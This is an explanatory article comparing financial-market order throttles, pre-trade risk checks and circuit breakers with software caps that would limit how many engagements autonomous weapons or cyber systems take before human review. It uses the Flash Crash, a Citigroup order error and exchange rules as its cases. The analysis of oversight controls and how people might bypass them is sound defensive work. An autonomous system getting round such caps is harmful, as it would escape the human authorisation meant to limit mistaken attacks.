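# Order throttles and pre-trade risk limits in financial markets as models for capping autonomous military action

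## How automated orders reach a market, and why war is compared with trading

Order throttles and pre-trade risk limits are software controls that exchanges, brokers and trading firms use to restrict how fast a trading program may send orders, what each order may contain, and how much risk the program may build up before a person has to step in. Trading programs act much faster than people can monitor them, and a faulty one can do a great deal of damage before anyone notices. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions once activated, raise a similar worry. Writers on military technology have compared the two since at least 2015, usually as a warning. The comparison also raises the question of whether a military could put similar limits on its own machines.

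### The path of an order

An exchange is a marketplace, now mostly a set of computers, that matches buyers with sellers under common rules. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of a security, such as a company's shares, usually with a price limit. Most investors do not have market access, which is the ability to send orders directly to an exchange. They go through a broker, a firm that has this access and trades on behalf of customers.

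Suppose a fund wants to sell 30,000 shares using a trading algorithm. The algorithm splits the sale into a hundred orders of 300 shares to avoid pushing the price down. It then produces the first order, which is to sell 300 shares at $20 or better.

The fund's own software can apply the first limits. It can refuse an order that is too large or too far from the current price, and it can count how many orders the algorithm has sent in the last second. The order then goes to the broker's gateway, the computer through which customers' orders enter the broker's system. There the broker can run its own checks, such as whether the customer has enough money or credit to cover the trade. Next, at the exchange's gateway, the exchange can count each participant's messages and reject orders with an absurd size or price. An order that passes these checks enters the matching engine, which a newsletter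 from the Chicago Fed, part of the US central bank, describes as the computer or computers that match and execute trades. If somebody is willing to pay $20, the trade happens within milliseconds or less.

After execution, the trade goes to clearing. A clearinghouse settles it, so that the money and the shares change hands, and the fund's position (what it holds or owes in that security) is now 300 shares smaller. Clearing happens too late to stop the order that led to the trade, but the clearinghouse and its member brokers can limit the next order by capping the position or the loss that a firm builds up during the day.

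The futures industry's trade association, FIA, advises using several of these places at once. Its *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) puts pre-trade controls at the trader, the broker or the exchange, and recommends controls close to the trading itself, rather than credit limits, as the main defence against accidental orders. FIA (2015), a letter to China's securities regulator, noted that a maximum order size can be set in the trading system or at the exchange. Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) called for risk controls at every step, including clearinghouses. This duplication is sensible. A check at the fund catches a mistake earliest, but the people who wrote the faulty algorithm may also have written the check. The exchange's check is independent of them, but it covers only the orders sent to that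 exchange, and a firm may be trading in several places.

An order can also skip part of the path. SEC (2010), the release in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule, describes the main arrangements. With direct market access, a customer's orders pass through the broker's systems on their way to the exchange. With sponsored access, the customer uses the broker's identifier but sends its orders straight to the exchange. Unfiltered or "naked" access is sponsored access in which no one checks the orders before they reach the exchange. Customers liked the shorter route because it was faster and kept their strategies private. The broker remained legally responsible for every trade under its identifier, though it might not know what those trades were. The SEC understood that some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls.

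The SEC gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The 2010 rule ended naked access by requiring brokers to apply their controls before orders reach the market. Ending the practice took a regulator, even though nearly all the brokers, investors and others who commented on the proposal supported its aim. Skipping the check was attractive largely because it saved time, and a military under fire would be even more tempted to skip checks for the same reason.

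### Three kinds of control

A throttle limits how many messages a participant may send in a given time, regardless of what they contain. A throttle set at 1,000 messages per second will delay or reject the 1,001st, even if it is a sensible order.

A pre-trade check is an automatic test that an order must pass before it reaches the market. The usual tests concern size, price and the customer's ability to pay. A check will refuse a single absurd order even when there are too few orders to approach a throttle's limit. But unless it also keeps a running total, it will let through any number of reasonable orders at any speed.

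A circuit breaker halts all trading in a security, or in a whole market, when prices move too far. Because it responds to the market and not to any one participant's behaviour, it stops firms that have done nothing wrong along with the one that caused the trouble. A trading firm can throttle or check its own orders, but only an exchange or a regulator can halt trading for everyone.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

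At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large asset manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies, to hedge its portfolio when investors were nervous. Buy orders were already dwindling. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official who had worked on the investigation, reports that standing orders to buy covered about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, 15,000 by 2:40, and about 1,000 a few minutes later. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, found that prices fell 5 to 6% within minutes. As the disorder spread, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices far from those of moments earlier, some at a penny or less per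 share. Even Procter & Gamble, a large and stable company, fell 36% before rising more than 25% in five minutes. By the end of the day, prices were roughly back to normal.

The exchange's own controls seem to have worked. CME Group (2010), which runs the E-Mini market, replied to the joint report that its credit controls, quantity limits, price bands and halt mechanism had all operated as designed, and that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. CME had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a limit on the size of single orders doesn't block a large sale split into small ones. Berman attributed the problem to the pace of the sale. He said the sell algorithm had no "price or time throttles", so it sold faster than buyers could keep up.

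He was using the word more loosely than exchanges do, to mean a limit inside the seller's own program. The program sold 75,000 contracts in the 19 minutes to 2:51, or about 66 a second, when a fast algorithm could send 1,000 orders a second. An exchange throttle loose enough for ordinary high-speed traders would probably not have slowed it. A useful speed limit that afternoon would have had to count contracts sold against the buyers available. Designers of limits on weapons must also choose what to count.

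The less well-known half of the explanation is that many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell pulled out on purpose, as they told SEC staff in interviews that summer. They suspected bad data because prices were moving so fast, or they were hitting their own limits on positions, risk and losses. Each pause was prudent for the firm that made it, but the pauses came at different times and in different ways, and together they removed the buyers. The SEC's remedy was a circuit breaker for single stocks, which no firm could have arranged by itself. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), a 10% price swing within five minutes obliges exchanges to stop trading in that stock for five minutes across all US markets.

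### From flash crash to "flash war"

In April 2015, as governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* used the Flash Crash to argue that automated systems could start a "flash war". In its main scenario, set in cyberspace, two countries have defences that automatically hack back at an intruder. Country A breaks into B's networks to steal information, B's system attacks A's infrastructure, A's system responds in kind, and the exchange widens without anyone choosing it. People who noticed in time could switch off their own side's retaliation, but the side that stopped first would be exposed to the other's attacks.

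Paul Scharre has since become the person most associated with the argument. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In *A Million Mistakes a Second*, published in Foreign Policy in 2018, he argued that militaries automate because fast reactions win battles, that people hand control to machines as the pace rises, and that accidents could then make a conflict escalate out of control. Stock markets had already had crashes of this sort, and regulators managed the risk with circuit breakers, "but battlefields lack these fail-safes," he wrote.

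Scharre held the same view when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said that war has no good equivalent of a trading halt and no way to call a timeout. He found the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing, but did not know how anyone would impose one in practice because of competition between militaries. He quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who had asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. The published summary of the interview nonetheless describes circuit breakers as "vital", so Scharre would like a safeguard that he thinks nobody knows how to build.

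He seems to be right about circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* also argues that a breaker depends on central control, which combat lacks, and proposes creating the missing authority by treaty. But the Flash Crash is weaker evidence for a flash war than these retellings imply. Berman said that the data did not support the view that high-frequency traders directly caused the crash. Seventeen such firms accounted for 40 to 50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, which was roughly normal for them, and they followed prices down but did not start the fall. Much of the damage came from firms that stopped trading, whereas a flash war would involve too much action.

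There is also little direct experience of machines fighting machines. Warships have had air and missile defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s, but Scharre notes that militaries have not used those modes widely in conflict, and he thinks that machine combat along a whole front may be several decades away. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to sort intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike plans. Those are planning tools, so the number of strikes is little evidence of how machines would behave when fighting each other.

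### What an action cap is

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon system against one target or group of targets. An action cap is a software-enforced limit on the number, rate or total of actions, including engagements, that an autonomous military system may take without new human authorization.

In an invented example, a group of armed drones guards a stretch of road, and their commander authorizes them to carry out up to four engagements in the next hour without asking. When they find a fifth target, the software refuses to release a weapon until an officer has reviewed what happened and granted a new allowance. The cap does not make the first four engagements lawful or wise. If the drones have mistaken a line of ambulances for an armoured column, the cap limits them to four wrong attacks before an officer has to review them, when there might otherwise have been forty.

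This is much closer to a throttle or a pre-trade check than to a circuit breaker, which is why those two controls should be examined separately. Scharre's doubt about a speed limit on warfare concerns a limit that would apply to all sides. A military could cap its own drones without an enemy's agreement, just as a trading firm can cap its own algorithm without asking its competitors. The usual objection, that war has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt trading, therefore does not apply to a limit that a military sets for itself.

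One-sided limits do harm in both markets and war, but to different parties. When firms all stop trading at once, they can hurt everyone in the market, because sellers need buyers. In war, neither side needs the other to keep shooting, so a cap that halts one side's weapons reduces the fighting, at least for the moment, and the harm falls on the side that stopped.

How much a cap hurts the side that adopts it depends on what is driving the other side. In the example of two countries whose systems hack back at each other, B's software might be allowed to retaliate three times before it must wait for a person. If A's system only answers attacks, the loop ends soon after the third retaliation, even if A never agreed to anything or knew the cap existed. But if people in country A have decided to attack, B's cap leaves its networks without an automatic reply while B waits for authorization.

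## Limits on how fast messages may be sent

The faster a machine may act, the more it can do while people decide whether to stop it. Exchanges have exact rules for how fast trading programs may send messages. A throttle needs only two settings, a number of messages and a length of time, but two throttles with the same settings can let through very different bursts, depending on how they count messages.

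### Three ways of counting

The easiest way to limit how many messages a broker can send each second is a fixed window. The exchange counts the broker's messages, rejects any over the limit, and resets the count to zero at the start of the next second. HKEX, which runs Hong Kong's stock exchange, uses this method, with windows that follow the actual clock. Brokers buy capacity in units called throttles, each worth 2 messages a second. If a broker with four throttles sends 12 messages between 10:23:36 and 10:23:37, the exchange accepts the first 8 and rejects the last 4.

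A limit of 8 messages per clock second is looser than a limit of 8 in any one-second period, because the broker can send a full batch on each side of the boundary between two windows. If the broker sends 8 messages at 10:23:36.99 and another 8 at 10:23:37.01, the exchange accepts all 16 within a fiftieth of a second. An exchange that mainly wants to keep its computers from overloading can tolerate this, but it would matter much more if each message launched a missile.

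A sliding window closes the gap by counting the messages accepted in the second before each new one arrives. If there were already 8, the computer refuses the new message. In the example, the whole first group is still less than a second old when the second group arrives, so the broker has to wait until 10:23:37.99. The computer has to store the arrival time of each recent message, whereas a fixed window needs only a running count.

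The third method is the token bucket, which holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each message uses one token, and the computer refuses any message sent when less than one token is left. With a bucket of 8 and a refill of 8 a second, the broker can send 8 messages at once. A fiftieth of a second later the bucket has regained only 0.16 of a token, so the next message can't go until an eighth of a second after the burst. Over a full second this bucket lets 16 messages through, 8 at once and 8 more as the tokens come back. A designer who wants no more than 8 messages in any second has to make B and r add up to 8, for instance with a bucket of 3 and a refill of 5.

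The token bucket seems the most useful of these methods for weapons, because it sets separate limits on the size of a burst and on the sustained rate. An air-defence battery might need to fire several interceptors within seconds and then none for a week, and a single limit per second or per hour suits that pattern badly.

### What happens to the excess

CME Group's *Messaging Controls*, the rules for its electronic futures platform, use a three-second window that starts with a firm's first message rather than at a set clock time. If the firm stays within its limit, the count resets when the window ends, and the next message starts a new one. Because the window is still fixed, a program that saved the rest of its messages for the end of one window could send about twice the limit in quick succession.

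The exchange responds to a breach in two steps. When new orders, changes to orders and various requests exceed 500 a second, it rejects further ones until the rate falls. Above 750, it terminates the session, which is the firm's connection for sending orders. A busy program that is working properly will presumably slow down when it meets rejections, while a broken one may continue and reach the higher threshold. Messages that fail the exchange's validity tests also count toward the limits. HKEX likewise rejects the excess first and ends the session after a severe breach. The same two steps would suit a weapon. Operators would have reason to disconnect a machine that keeps requesting permission to fire at the same rate after several refusals, even if none of the requests looked wrong.

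At CME Group, cancellations have thresholds of 1,000 and 1,500, twice as high as those for new orders. Mass quotes, with which a professional dealer updates many prices in one message, are exempt from both sets of thresholds but have their own, at 400 and 750 a second. If a dealer passes 400, the exchange also tries to cancel all its standing quotes. The higher thresholds for cancellations make sense, since an exchange that refused cancellations would trap firms in orders they were trying to withdraw. Likewise, a weapon system's commands to abort, return or stand down should not count toward its launch limit, as they would if a designer throttled all commands together.

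Hong Kong's exchange tells brokers to queue surplus messages and send them in the next window. A weapon's cap should instead discard refused requests and require the machine to find and identify the target again before submitting another request. An order to buy shares at $20 or less is usually still sensible a second later, but a launch request that has waited five minutes may not be, because the truck it targeted could have driven off and a bus could have parked in its place.

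Mismatched clocks are another problem. HKEX warns that if a broker's clock differs from the exchange's, messages the broker meant to send in two time windows can arrive in one, and it recommends synchronising with GPS. Armies jam GPS, so a cap on weapons shouldn't depend on several machines having synchronised clocks. A launcher that counts its own launches using its own clock avoids this problem.

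CME Group also runs a test system with thresholds of 20 and 70 instead of 500 and 750, where firms can see how their programs behave under a throttle. A military would need something similar in its exercises, because crews who first encountered the cap in combat would probably mistake it for a malfunction and look for a way around it.

### Limits on unanswered messages

An exchange can also restrict speed by capping the number of unacknowledged messages instead of setting a maximum rate. Cboe's *Message in Flight Settings*, which cover its futures exchange, apply such caps to the messages that an order handler (the computer that receives firms' orders) passes to a matching engine. At most 64 messages may be unacknowledged between one handler and one engine. If the total across all engines passes 1,024, the handler stops reading what the firm sends until the total drops below 960. The gap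 between those two figures keeps the handler from stopping and starting with every message.

If the engine acknowledges each message in a thousandth of a second, a limit of 64 outstanding messages allows up to 64,000 a second. If the engine slows down and takes a tenth of a second, the same limit allows only 640. The allowed rate therefore falls automatically when the receiving end falls behind, which doesn't happen with an ordinary throttle. CME Group's *CME Globex Market Segment Gateway Safeguards* describes another limit on waiting messages. When a message arrives in pieces, the exchange takes at least 3 microseconds to process it and holds the session's later messages behind it. If more than 15 are waiting (50 on BrokerTec, the company's bond-trading platform), the exchange logs the session out and rejects the waiting messages. It continues to process other firms' messages in the meantime.

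The military version would count engagements that nobody has assessed. A machine with a limit of four would stop after four unassessed engagements until an officer had looked at the result of at least one and reported back. If an assessment takes ten minutes, one officer can release at most six further engagements an hour, however fast the machine is. One advantage over a fixed rate is that nobody has to guess in advance how quickly people can review what the machine does. But a tired officer can release the next engagement by marking the last one as assessed without looking at the result, and a machine that loses contact with its officers will stop when it reaches the limit, even if it is under attack.

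### Charging for excess messages

Some exchanges let firms send as many messages as they like but charge those whose messages rarely lead to trades. *Stochastic simulation framework for the Limit Order Book using liquidity motivated agents* (2015) reports that the London Stock Exchange at the time allowed 500 quotes per trade without charge and charged 5 pence for each further order.

CME Group's *Messaging Efficiency Program* (2025) charges firms that send too many messages for the amount they trade. During the main trading hours, changing an order scores 1 point, cancelling one scores 3, and placing a new one scores nothing. The exchange divides the total by the number of contracts the firm traded. A firm that changes 60,000 orders, cancels 40,000 and trades 9,000 contracts scores 180,000 points, which gives a ratio of 20 to 1. If that exceeds the benchmark for the product, the firm owes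 $1,000 for the day. Firms that send 50,000 messages or fewer are exempt, and the benchmark gets stricter as a firm sends more. The exchange automatically waives the charge for one breach a month, unless the ratio was more than six times the benchmark.

The bill arrives at the end of the second month after the breach. It may persuade a firm's managers to rewrite a wasteful program, but it comes too late to stop one that is malfunctioning. CME Group therefore also keeps its throttle and has a harsher rule for extreme cases. A firm that sends more than 10 million messages in a day with a ratio above 500 to 1 risks a $10,000 surcharge and having its connection closed, and it must explain the failure in writing. For futures on SOFR, a US interest rate, the exchange lowered those limits to 5 million messages and a ratio of 50 to 1, effective 5 January 2026.

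### The evidence from Oslo and Milan

Two European exchanges introduced such charges in 2012, and researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether they did damage. In Milan, the fee applied from 2 April to firms that entered more than 100 orders per trade in a day. It began at 1 euro cent for each extra order, rose to 2.5 cents, and was capped at €1,000 per firm per day. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, over the two months before the fee and the two months after.

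They found that depth, the quantity available for immediate trading, fell by about 20% at the best prices and 30% across the best five price levels. The average effect of trades on prices rose by around 45%, so trading would have cost large investors more. The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, didn't change significantly. Depth also fell across all trading venues combined, so the missing orders hadn't just moved to rival exchanges.

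The Italian regulator's own study, cited by Friederich and Payne, found that the market's average ratio of orders to trades fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less once the fee began. A fee of at most €1,000 a day seems too small to have this effect. The study also found that only seven firms had been averaging more than 100 orders per trade, and the exchange collected almost nothing. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms affected feared provoking the regulator into harsher measures. If so, the fee worked much like a hard limit.

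Oslo's fee started on 1 September 2012, at 0.05 kroner for each message beyond 70 per completed order. In *Throttling hyperactive robots*, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) compared stocks that had high ratios of messages to completed orders before the fee with stocks that did not, and found no significant change in spreads, depth or volatility after it began. They also found no deterioration when they compared Oslo with rival exchanges trading the same shares. According to the exchange, no trader had yet paid the fee.

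Jørgensen and colleagues think the difference lies in how the two exchanges counted orders. Milan counted every order, day by day. Oslo counted by the month, so a firm could make up for a busy day with quiet ones. It also left out orders that stayed in the market for more than a second and changes that improved the price or quantity. This spared dealers who continuously offer to buy and sell. When prices rise, such a dealer raises both its buying and its selling price. The higher buying price is an improvement for other traders and doesn't count, so only about half of the dealer's changes add to its ratio.

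DirectEdge, an American trading venue, introduced a monthly limit of 100 messages per trade in June 2012 and dropped it three months later because, as Friederich and Payne report, the limit had discouraged useful orders along with wasteful ones. This suggests that the exemptions mattered more than the monthly counting.

The contrast between Oslo and Milan is weaker than it looks because the Oslo result is imprecise. With the fullest set of controls, the estimated effect was a fall in depth of about 48,000 kroner, or 18% of that spring's average of 267,000. That is close to the Italian figure, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could have been zero. Brokers with high ratios in May had much lower ones by September, but extreme months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway.

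The Italian result is also in dispute. *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2017), a working paper, studied the same fee and Italy's later transaction tax. Using German firms and small Italian companies for comparison, it found that neither measure had a meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. It remains plausible that a crude count does more harm than a careful one, but these studies don't settle the question.

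A military has no obvious use for the charge itself, because a fee wouldn't deter a machine and a penalty for its commander would come after the damage. The counting rules are more useful. The Oslo exchange didn't count completed orders worth less than 500 kroner, which made it harder for a trader to improve its ratio with a few tiny trades. If an army judged its machines by engagements per confirmed enemy target, its officers could similarly improve the ratio by confirming more targets.

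### How many launches before a person can stop them

The token bucket gives a simple upper limit on what a faulty weapon can do before somebody intervenes. Let B be the most launches it may make at once, r the rate at which the allowance refills, and T the time from the first wrong launch until a human order to stop takes effect. At the first wrong launch the bucket holds at most B tokens. During the time T it gains at most rT more. Each launch uses up one token, so the number of launches, N, cannot exceed the sum:

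N ≤ B + rT

Suppose that a launcher may fire 4 missiles at once and one more every 5 minutes, and that people need 10 minutes to stop it. The bound is 4 + 10/5, or 6 launches. The launcher fires four immediately, a fifth after 5 minutes, and a sixth just as the order to stop arrives. The 10 minutes must include the time for somebody to notice the problem, for somebody with authority to decide, and for the order to reach the machine, so planners who count only the decision will make T too small.

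The table shows how the bound changes with the settings. All of the cases are invented.

| Capped action | Burst B | Refill r | Response time T | Most actions N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launches, as above | 4 | 1 per 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 |
| The same, with a slow response | 4 | 1 per 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 16 |
| The same, with no burst | 1 | 1 per 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 |
| Attacks on computers | 4 | 1 per second | 10 minutes | 604 |

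The bound is attractive because it holds whether the machine went wrong through a programming error, a bad sensor or an enemy trick, even if the designers didn't foresee the cause. But the counter has to keep working when the rest of the machine fails, so it should run on separate hardware that the targeting software can't change. The order to stop also has to reach the machine. If the enemy cuts communications, T has no upper limit and the launches continue at rate r until the missiles run out. If r is set to zero, the machine instead stops after B launches until a person renews its allowance. The bound also applies to each bucket separately, so ten launchers with a bucket each could fire 60 missiles in total.

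The formula also doesn't measure how much harm each launch does, so six missiles fired at empty trucks count the same as six fired at apartment buildings.

The difficult part is choosing B and r. Imagine that 20 missiles are approaching a ship over 10 minutes, and that its crew needs at least one interceptor for each. If the navy will tolerate no more than 6 mistaken launches in those 10 minutes, no setting can satisfy both demands. The cap has to allow at least 20 launches to protect the ship and at most 6 to contain a fault. (An enemy might also send decoys to use up the allowance.)

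One option is to shorten T by keeping an officer at the console with a stop button. If the stop takes effect within a minute, a burst of 4 and a refill of 2 a minute would allow 24 launches over the 10-minute attack but only 6 before the officer could stop a fault. Another is to set separate caps, with a generous one for incoming missiles and a strict one for anything that might have people in it. The machine would then have to tell the two apart, and the fault may be that it can't. So the generous cap should depend on a test the machine is unlikely to get wrong, such as whether the target is flying at three times the speed of sound, which no airliner does.

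### Whether physical war is slow enough already

A missile expert might object that launchers don't need throttles because their hardware already limits the rate of fire. Trading programs need them because they can send a thousand orders a second at almost no cost, whereas a launcher holds a few missiles, takes time to reload, and fires at targets that may be many minutes away.

For a single launcher, a cap on the launch rate often adds nothing to the limit set by the magazine. The most missiles it can fire in a given period is the smallest of the number the cap allows, the number the magazine holds, and the number the machine can physically fire in that time. If a launcher carries 6 missiles, a cap of 6 launches in 10 minutes has no effect unless the crew can reload within those 10 minutes. The magazine is also the better safeguard, because a software error cannot add missiles to it. A military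 that wants to limit an autonomous launcher could therefore load fewer missiles.

A long flight gives people time to prevent harm only if the weapon accepts a recall order on the way. If it does, every missile still in the air when the order arrives can turn away. With a flight time of 5 minutes, the example's bound falls from 6 hits to 5, and if the flight takes longer than the 10-minute response, none of the missiles hits anything. Designers could therefore reduce harm a lot, even without a throttle, by making weapons that accept a recall, though an enemy who learned to forge the order could also turn them away.

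The objection fails for large numbers of cheap weapons. If an army has 300 drones in the air and each carries one warhead, each drone's magazine limits it to one strike, but all 300 could strike within a minute. A rate cap on the whole group would slow the attack, provided that the drones shared a count of strikes.

Officers can also approve targets faster than weapons can reach them. Targeting software could propose 200 targets in a few seconds for aircraft that will need hours to reach them, but those hours don't make the review more careful if an officer approves the whole list in five minutes. The software could be limited to showing an officer a few unreviewed targets at a time, much as Cboe limits unacknowledged messages. This wouldn't ensure that the officer reads each one properly, but it would remove the pressure to hurry through a long queue.

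### Cyber operations as the closest match

Cyber operations aren't limited by ammunition or, to any meaningful degree, by flight time. A program can use the same code to attack one computer or ten thousand, faster than anybody can read the alerts. A rate cap would therefore restrict cyber operations more than any other military activity. In the table, a cap of one attack a second, which is slow for software, allows 604 attacks during a 10-minute response. To bring the total back to 6, designers would have to allow only one attack every 5 minutes after the opening burst.

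That would slow the software enormously, but the delay may be tolerable if the cap covers the right actions. In the earlier example of two countries whose systems hack back at each other, the defender's software can respond to an intruder by blocking the connection, disconnecting infected machines and restoring files, all inside its own network. These actions don't need a cap, for much the same reason that an exchange lets firms cancel orders more freely than place new ones. Only attacks on somebody else's network would count toward the cap. The defender would still protect itself at full speed and would give up only fast retaliation, which is the part most likely to widen the conflict.

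The natural place for the counter is at the gateways of a military's own network, because attacks launched from that network have to leave through them, much as a customer's orders pass through a broker's gateways. Code that copies itself is much harder to limit, because the copies run on other people's machines and their messages don't pass through the military's gateways. A cap would have to restrict the copying itself, and do so on computers the attacker doesn't control. It would probably be wiser not to release self-copying code under automatic control at all.

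Counting commands is too crude, because a single command might switch off anything from one laptop to a hospital. A cap could instead count the machines affected or exclude some kinds of target, but the software would need to know what a machine does before attacking it, and often it won't.

A cap on fast cyber attacks could also make slower forms of war less likely. If an automated exchange of cyber attacks spread into the networks that carry a country's nuclear warnings or orders, its leaders might think the disruption was preparation for a first strike. Any missiles would take many minutes to arrive, but the leaders might have only those minutes to decide what to do.

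## Checks on each order before it is sent

Only a pre-trade check can catch a single disastrous order, because a throttle limits only how fast orders are sent. American law requires brokers to run these checks on every order for shares and other securities.

### What the American rule requires

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange or lets its customers do so. Paragraph (c)(1) of the rule deals with financial risk (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Under (c)(1)(i), the broker must reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold. Under (c)(1)(ii), it must reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of bounds or they duplicate other orders. It can apply the price and size limits to each order separately or to all orders sent over a short period.

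Paragraph (c)(2) covers legal duties. The broker must block orders that fail any legal requirement that applies before entry, such as respecting a trading halt (c)(2)(i), and orders for securities the customer may not trade (c)(2)(ii). Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use its trading systems (c)(2)(iii). After a trade, the broker's surveillance staff must immediately receive a report of it (c)(2)(iv). Paragraphs (d) and (e) cover who controls the checks, reviews them and certifies them.

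The rule sets no numerical limits. Brokers choose their own, which must be "reasonably designed" for the purpose. *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable limits on duplicate and erroneous orders.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the checks apply whether a trader types an order or a computer generates it. A broker may check by hand only if no electronic system handles the order before the trade, as when a floor broker takes it by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket. Once anyone enters the order into a trading system, the check must be automatic. The same principle would suit weapons. If an officer picks a target and software then guides the missile, the software should still check the target, because an officer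 can mistype coordinates just as a trader can mistype a price.

The staff also ruled out "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a bad order through and immediately sends a cancellation. The order might trade before the cancellation arrives. A recall order to a missile in flight could also arrive too late, so it makes a good second safeguard but can't replace a check before launch.

The market access rule applies to securities, not futures, so it would not have covered the E-Mini sale that preceded the Flash Crash even if it had been in force by then. In June 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611, which restricts trading a share at a worse price than another exchange displays, and to adjust paragraph (b) of the market access rule to match. Paragraph (b) exempts brokers that carry orders between exchanges under Rule 611 from every check except the one for apparent mistakes. The proposal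 would remove that exemption for shares, keep a similar one for options, and leave the checks in paragraph (c) unchanged. The release set no date for a final vote, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*.

### Size, price and repetition

The simplest of the usual checks is a maximum order size. On its American exchanges, for example, Cboe rejects any order for more than 25,000 shares unless the firm changes that limit (Cboe, 2026). A firm can also cap an order's value, which is the number of shares multiplied by the limit price, but the default is no cap. With the default settings, an order for 25,000 shares at $1,000 each, or $25 million, passes both checks.

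An order for 25,000 shares might equal a few seconds' trading in a giant company but several days' trading in a tiny one. Cboe therefore lets a firm reject orders above a chosen percentage of the stock's average daily volume over the past 20 days.

A price band compares the order's limit price with the best price available on the other side. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $20, and the firm has set a band of 10%. If a trader means to sell at $20 but types $2, the order is 90% below the best offer, so the exchange rejects it. An order to sell at $18.50 passes. For shares, the band is off until the firm turns it on, and the firm can't set it wider than 20% for shares priced at $10 or more. If the firm sets both a percentage and a dollar limit, Cboe applies whichever is looser.

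When the exchange has no current price for comparison, it checks share orders against the price of the last trade or, failing that, the previous day's close. For options in ordinary trading hours, it skips the test. Skipping a test because the data are missing is a choice to trust the order, and weapons designers will likewise have to decide whether to skip a check when a sensor or radio link fails.

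The duplicate test compares each new order with the one before. If too many orders in a row match in security, price, quantity and direction, Cboe either rejects the repeats or blocks all the firm's new orders on that connection until somebody asks for a reset. A limit of ten would stop the malfunctioning algorithm in the SEC's example after about a hundredth of a second and $60,000 of orders. But a broken program that alternated between orders for 300 and 301 shares would never trigger the test, because no order would match the one before it.

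### Citigroup's mistaken sale

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, describes an error by a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022. The trader typed the value of the sale into the field for the number of units of a share index. The software multiplied that number by the price of a unit, presumably about $7,700, and produced a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

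| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Blocked on arrival in the algorithmic trading system | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was running | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's order system used two kinds of limit. A trader can't override a hard block, which refuses the order, but can override a soft block, which only warns the trader. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counted 711 warnings for this basket, 65 from hard blocks and 646 from soft ones. The authority supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The warnings all appeared in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through about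 40 screens. The trader overrode every soft block at once without having to scroll.

Both regulators criticised the design of that window, but a second window showed a single figure, the total value of what was left, and the trader still clicked "OK". The figure was about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale. A clear warning may not work much better than a cluttered one on somebody who has clicked through hundreds of false alarms before.

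The hard blocks did work, but they applied to individual stocks rather than the whole basket. One stopped an order for any single stock worth more than $2 billion. The average stock in the mistaken basket came to about $1.3 billion, so a typical line passed. After the incident, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million, but 349 stocks just under that limit could add up to $87 billion. The London desk needed a hard block on the value of the whole basket. The FCA noted that Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013.

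The system also dropped the lines that the hard blocks had refused and let the trader send the rest. But 65 hard-block warnings on one basket were strong evidence that something was wrong with all of it, and the system should have refused the whole basket until somebody had found out why. Likewise, if targeting software proposes 40 targets and 6 of them are on a list of protected sites, an officer shouldn't simply go ahead with the other 34.

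Citigroup avoided a far larger loss because its selling algorithm spread the sale over the rest of the day in line with normal trading volume, and so sold only about $100 million a minute. While it ran, four further controls suspended 242 orders. The FCA found that the bank had loosened one important control of this sort when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, and had not reviewed the setting since. An army might likewise loosen a limit on its autonomous weapons in the first week of a war and then fail to review it.

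The staff monitoring the system did not catch the mistake in time. The team that normally monitored the bank's own trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. The PRA found that software used by another group had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That group emailed about the problem at 9:31. By then the trader had already discovered the error and cancelled the remaining orders, at 9:10, 14 minutes after entering them.

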